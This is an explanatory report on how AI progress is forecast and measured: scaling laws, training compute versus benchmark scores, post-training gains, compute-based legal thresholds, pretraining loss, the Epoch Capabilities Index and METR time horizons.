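A *scaling law* is a formula for how loss falls toward its floor as compute grows. It describes *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted this one:

loss = F + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and F is the floor on the loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that when compute is divided optimally between N and D, the exponent on compute is the product of the exponents on N and D divided by their sum, which is 0.154 here. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss above the floor by about 30%. The curve is so regular that researchers have fitted it to small runs and predicted the loss of runs more than 300 times larger.

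Each curve relating loss to training compute applies to one training recipe. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding company Magic trained models of increasing size with its own recipe, and loss fell smoothly, as usual. One model matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP. A forecaster who knew only the compute of the two models would have expected DeepSeek's to be much better.

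Predicting capability from compute also requires converting loss into success on tasks. Many tasks take several steps, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right independently with probability q, it completes a task of r steps with probability q^r.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
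| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 80% to 99% seems to learn a 20-step task suddenly. Scoring with partial credit would show the steady progress.

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast because scores on individual tasks jump at different times. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) followed 11 model designs at 36 sizes over a 100,000-fold range of compute and found that average scores traced an S-shaped curve. Extrapolating that curve to ten times more compute gave an error of 6 percentage points for the average on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, compared with a typical error of 18 points for a single task.

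### How much of the difference between models compute explains

A detailed test of the link comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

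ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + effect of release date + effect of developer

The log-odds on the left of the equation straighten the S-shaped curve into a line. According to the equation, ten times the compute raises a score from 5% to 10%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. A rule in percentage points can therefore hold only in the middle of the curve. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only above 10^24 FLOP. Below that, most models did no better than guessing.

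Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers. Adding release date and developer to the equation still left nearly half of the variation in the full sample unexplained. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

Training compute is much more closely linked to performance among the best models. In the equation, compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top scorer early in the sample, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. The two results are compatible because the estimated compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency.

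The 5,000-fold figure depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their estimate, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from a website that estimates the size of undisclosed models. Epoch AI put it at 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixtieth as much. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 2 × 10^26. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5 between the two models, and the table applies the 0.79 slope to each estimate.

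| GPT-4.5's training compute | Rise in log-odds due to compute | Share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 | 76% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 | 117% |

Compute is the main factor in every estimate, but in the lowest one, better methods also explain a good deal. Compute was still the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates.

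The slope also varies with size. Among the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger half. Anyone who fits a trend to small models and extends it to large ones may expect more than twice the true gain.

Some of the data are also circular. When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. The models with inferred compute, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fit a curve of scores against compute partly because Epoch AI used a similar curve to estimate their compute.

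Other samples suggest that compute sets a limit on performance and that later training determines how close a model gets to it. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few underlying abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and estimated the highest score achievable at each level of pretraining compute. That limit rose steadily with compute, while the scores of models straight out of pretraining often did not. On the tasks in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the type of training explained 86% of the variation in success among 19 open models, and model size explained 9%. That sample is small and covers a narrow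 skill, but it deliberately mixes base models with reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times more compute than the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

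GPT-5 was nonetheless the better model. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. At the rate they estimate capability grows with compute under a fixed recipe, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times more compute to match GPT-5. The estimates for single model families range from 16 to 110 times.

tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, to estimate how much extra pretraining compute should improve a model. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted, so it had not broken the scaling law. But OpenAI had found a more efficient way to improve its models through *post-training*, the stages after pretraining.

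The most important of these new techniques was *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. It learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so they could increase post-training many times while adding little to total compute. In a rough example from Epoch AI, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

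An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows the effect more directly. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1, the first reasoning model, started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%. At Denain's 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching that gain through pretraining alone would have taken about 260 times the compute. Part of the improvement came from o1's longer reasoning, which uses more compute per answer.

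Better data contributed too. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of well-designed problems, and developers train on text that stronger models have written. Generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, and GPT-4o, the larger model that wrote it, needed far more compute to train. A FLOP total for phi-4's training run alone leaves out most of that work.

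OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because a large one takes longer to test and costs more to run through millions of practice problems, while rivals were gaining customers. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Post-training gains require little extra compute only while post-training is a small part of the total. If pretraining stays at 100 units of compute and post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch AI cites, post-training will use as much compute as pretraining after eight months.

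| Month | Post-training | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If post-training starts at about 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in post-training compute doubles total training compute, and a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to larger training runs within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

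Evidence from late 2026 gives that prediction mixed support. In December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement alongside Anthropic's published loss figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For comparison, 10^26 FLOP is five times GPT-4's training compute and a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The most capable models may therefore still have been those trained with the most compute, but much of the year's progress came from runs that a forecaster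 using the 5× trend would have considered small.

### Compute outside the final run

Training compute normally means the compute used in the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that run's share of a company's research computing. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took research spending from the companies' stock-market filings and converted each released model's training FLOP into dollars at cloud prices.

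| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. All three shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Epoch AI's estimate for one of the OpenAI models, Sora Turbo, ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The shares are also of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a large planned run does.

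A forecaster who assumes that a company's entire research budget goes into its next model would overestimate that model's compute by a factor of 4 to 10. Research spending and final-run compute can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's research compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model got smaller, so a forecaster who tracked only final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

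The unequal shares also affect who can catch up. A company that copies methods proven elsewhere can skip many of the experiments, so it should need less total compute than the leader did for the same result. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Scores as a function of spending

Once developers had trained models to reason at length, the compute a model uses while working became a second major input to its score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in 2026 by giving AI agents token budgets of different sizes. *More compute, more capability* includes tests on hacking exercises, whose length AISI measured by the time a skilled human needs to complete them. AISI then estimated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%.

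With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per exercise, the leading model's horizon was about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it was about 14 hours. The model's measured capability therefore rose about sevenfold with no change in its training compute.

Fixed token budgets understate an agent's ability most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer. No model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If a small budget cuts the agent off, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

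The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier found that time horizons on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A trend 60% steeper than the earlier one would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, or growth of about 17× a year instead of 6×. AISI fitted the two figures to different periods, so this calculation only illustrates how much a testing choice can matter.

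Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores against compute and compare generations of models over the same range. They add that a flat curve may reflect a poor way of using the tokens rather than the model's real limit.

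In July 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a guide to measures based on such curves. The guide uses s_A(x) for an agent's score and s_H(x) for a human's, where x is expenditure in dollars, tokens or time. If the agent's curve flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If the curve keeps rising, an evaluator can report how fast it rises, how much the agent must spend to reach a fixed score, or how much it can spend before a human would be better value.

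METR calls that last quantity the *expenditure horizon*: the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six long agent runs, most of which cost more in experiments than in tokens, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when rechecked, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At the human rate, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speed gain of about 1.2%.

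Expenditure horizons describe an ability in terms of a budget and a price, which training compute cannot do. But they require a human curve for comparison, and METR's depends on a very rough estimate of the cost of people's time. The measure also stops working once agents beat humans at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross.

### Legal thresholds

Policymakers adopted training compute as a proxy for capability while the simple link between the two still held. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President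 Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for such rules in their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, regulators can check the figure afterwards, and cutting compute to avoid the rule usually makes the model less capable. Heim and Koessler proposed using the threshold as a first filter to choose which models deserve a closer look, and wanted regulators to base later decisions on tests of the models themselves. A filter only needs to place the most capable models above the threshold, so compute does not have to predict scores exactly.

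Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that a fixed number goes out of date. She preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

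Later evidence supports Hooker's point about small models. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. At that pace, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 2 × 10^23 about two years later, far below both legal thresholds. Distillation widens the gap between counted compute and capability, because most rules leave out the larger model's compute. The EU's rules, unlike the Biden order, count compute spent generating synthetic data.

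Compute thresholds are easier to defend for identifying frontier models than for identifying models with older abilities, and the defence depends on where the threshold is set. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4 and most of the leading models of the following two years, so the EU's threshold covered the models it was meant to cover. Only a few models on that list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027. If McCandlish's figure is right, several of the strongest models of 2026 are below that threshold.

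California's law partly avoids the problem because its main duties fall on companies. A single run above 10^26 FLOP makes its developer a "frontier developer", which must report serious safety incidents. The largest frontier developers must also publish a safety framework. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

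Proposed international agreements have less room to adjust. Many would monitor only the largest computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model on smaller ones. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines that assumption, because runs below 10^26 FLOP have already advanced the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed could complete a run of about that size in a year.

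## Do loss, benchmark indexes and task length track progress better than compute?

As training compute has become a weaker guide to ability, forecasters have relied more on measurements of the models themselves, mainly pretraining loss, indexes that combine many benchmarks, and the length of task a model can complete. A good measure changes when ability changes, follows a trend steady enough to extend, is hard to game, and allows comparisons between laboratories. Training compute does best on resistance to gaming and comparability, because an auditor can count FLOP at any company. It does worst at tracking changes in ability.

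### Pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The evaluator repeats this for every token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

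That figure comes from data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5, before post-training, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki argued that most of the intelligence in AI systems comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also proposed that developers agree on limits, expressed partly in terms of loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

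In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. At the first rate, loss would take nine years to fall from 0.902, the loss of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, to 0.70. At the second rate, it would take 1.3 years.

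The slow period is a problem for using loss as a general measure of progress. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with about the same loss, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A forecaster who followed only loss would have concluded in late 2025 that OpenAI had hardly improved its models since 2023.

### What loss misses

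On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The table pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both sets of figures come from Kaplan's reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Epoch AI's own index.

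| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. If scores rose in proportion to the drop in loss, o3, whose loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, would score less than one point higher than GPT-4o, but it scores 22 points higher. o3 also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Kaplan found the same pattern in three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

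These examples come from the period when reasoning models first appeared, so they may overstate the usual gap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the gap for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear model that predicts each one's Epoch score from its base model's loss and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved (the 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%). Loss therefore tracks a good part of progress, but a forecast based on loss alone would predict only about half the improvement. Ivanov does not know whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

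### Why did loss start to fall faster in 2026?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of how the company measured it, partly because OpenAI tested its models on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so he expected their loss to fall faster on code than on text in general. Ivanov found evidence against this for open-weight models. He calculated their loss separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text hardly changed his results. But he could not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

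OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, and its curve may not correct for this. The change came too early to have caused a break in February 2026, but it could have made the earlier line too flat. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. That would raise the loss per token and hide some of the progress before 2026, making the ratio of 7.1 too high.

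gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued. Around March 2026, a model with the code name Spud brought two years of that research into one training run, and larger runs followed within months. On this account, the steep part of the curve is mostly catch-up, like the fast growth in training compute after 2012, and will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Anthropic's curve fits this reading. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR now gives a range of four to ten times for OpenAI's acceleration, depending on how it fits the trend.

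In a research note of 5 December, METR reported that neither the Epoch index nor its own METR Capability Index shows a clear break when loss began to fall faster. Its tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Both indexes let models write at length, so a model can gain on them through better reasoning with little change in loss. OpenAI improved its models mainly through reasoning before 2026 and, if METR is right, has since made more of its progress through pretraining.

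### Comparing losses, and gaming them

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses per token are not on the same scale, because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,700, the loss per token is 0.69, which is inside the window where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The companies also test on different text, each using its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even the slopes need the correction for tokens, since in this example the second company's loss per token would fall 24% more slowly for the same progress.

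A shared test set would remove both problems, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could make one fairly easily. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they worry more about gaming. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also change its tokenizer, train on an objective other than next-token prediction, or include data that worsen the loss in ways that are hard to undo. Some of these changes might have legitimate reasons, so it would be hard to say what counts as cheating.

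A company has reason to overstate its loss if it is under a cap, and to understate it if it wants to impress investors. Figures that a company measured for its own research are less likely to be distorted in either direction, so OpenAI's existing data is more trustworthy than similar data would be after a cap took effect.

Kaplan warns that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues agree that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI better at research than any human. They also point out that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods under a cap, and could use them all at once if the cap ended. They support the proposal anyway, because a slower pace would allow more time and companies could add other limits later.

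### Capability indexes

Any single benchmark becomes less useful for tracking progress as models approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. The test can therefore hardly distinguish the models that came after GPT-4, although it clearly separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.

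The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale with *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Its formula is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives an example with a_b set to 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

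A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores. Models do not need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. GPT-3.5 and a 2025 model can therefore share a scale even though no benchmark distinguishes both of them well from models of similar ability. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and the size of a point depends only on that choice.

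The best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year as Epoch AI's trend for the best models. Comparing pairs of models suggests a larger speed-up, though two scores are a cruder guide than a fitted trend. Scores rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), or 5 points a year. They rose from 135.2 for OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), or 16 points a year.

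The early slope is less certain than the later one because old models took few of the current tests. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-3.5's 90% range is 104 to 122. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is held fixed, the early slope is 11 points a year with GPT-3.5 at 104 and 3.5 points a year with it at 122. Gemini 3 Pro's range is only 7 points wide.

### Testing whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated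 the test.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards gradually did almost as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish the growth rate. The hyperbola and the pair of lines give similar predictions six months ahead but very different ones six years ahead.

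WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect.

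In a late-2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after the first speed-up and Anthropic after the second, so the trend of the best model seems industry-wide but follows one company at a time. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, in which case the second would not be a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

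The choice of models matters within one company too. METR plotted Anthropic's released and unreleased models on Anthropic's index and drew a trend of about 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with different selections, such as only public models or only the largest family at each date. A jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well.

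### How far to trust an index

Public ECI scores are fairly good for comparing laboratories because Epoch AI applies one method to all of them. Anthropic's version also uses the company's unpublished benchmarks, and according to online notes about Epoch AI, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For the models in the table above, the two versions differ by less than three points, so Kaplan's argument does not depend on which one he used.

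Companies can raise an index by training on material close to the benchmarks, and the effect can be hard to see in the index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from benchmark scores by a similar method and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means it roughly halved each year. Zhu then removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the questions in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure. A forecaster who checks only that the ranking is stable can therefore still use a badly wrong growth rate.

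### Time horizons

To estimate time horizons, METR records how long skilled people take to finish a set of software tasks. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty, and the model may work for much less time than a person would.

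METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3× a year. It noted that growth might have been faster in 2024, but had only six data points for that. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimate for recent models became about 3.5 months, or 10× a year, after METR added and removed tasks for a new version of the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, puts it at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and, on a new and harder set of tasks, as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

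The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and applies different growth rates to the 20 months that followed.

| Growth rate applied | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 9 months | 4.7 hours | 5.8× too low |
| METR's estimate of March 2025 | 7 months | 7.2 hours | 3.7× too low |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5.2 months | 15 hours | 1.8× too low |
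| METR's estimate of early 2026 | 3.5 months | 52 hours | 1.9× too high |

Chip sales gave the worst forecast, as expected, since they are the measure furthest removed from task length. Training compute came closer than METR's own first trend, but probably by luck, since no theory ties a doubling of compute to a doubling of task length. The last row overshoots partly because METR changed its tasks, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests.

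Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the time horizon much more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for these errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who tried a task and failed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date of any milestone by about four months. The growth rate would also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

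The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Horizons have kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, so recent growth probably reflects more improvement than the same growth did at the start.

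The task set also has too few long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes most of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and estimating it means extending the fitted curve to lengths with few data. METR's newer tasks extend the range, but each extension costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each would cost more than a million dollars. With a doubling every 3.6 months, models go from 8 hours to 32 in about seven months, so the new tasks may also be too short within a year.

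Time horizons are good for comparing models from different laboratories, since METR gives all models the same tasks. Companies can raise their models' time horizons by training on similar software problems, which they want to do anyway. METR's results also depend on how many tokens it allows an agent to use, as AISI's tests of hacking exercises showed.

### A scale without equal steps

The ECI rises linearly, perhaps with a change in slope, while time horizons grow exponentially. People use both to describe AI progress as a whole, though neither measures ability itself. Lewis argues that the two show nearly the same trend on different scales. A time horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of the model's total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in hours.

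A forecaster needs an *interval scale*, on which each step represents the same amount, to say that progress has doubled in speed or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Saying that a model is twice as capable also requires a true zero. Lewis thinks AI has neither kind of scale. If ability were proportional to task length, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance on Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was on having no AI, because its task length is more than double that of Opus 4.5.

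The distances between models' ECI scores depend on the logistic curve used to calculate them. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis considers this effect small, since ECI scores have a 0.97 correlation with the models' rank order.

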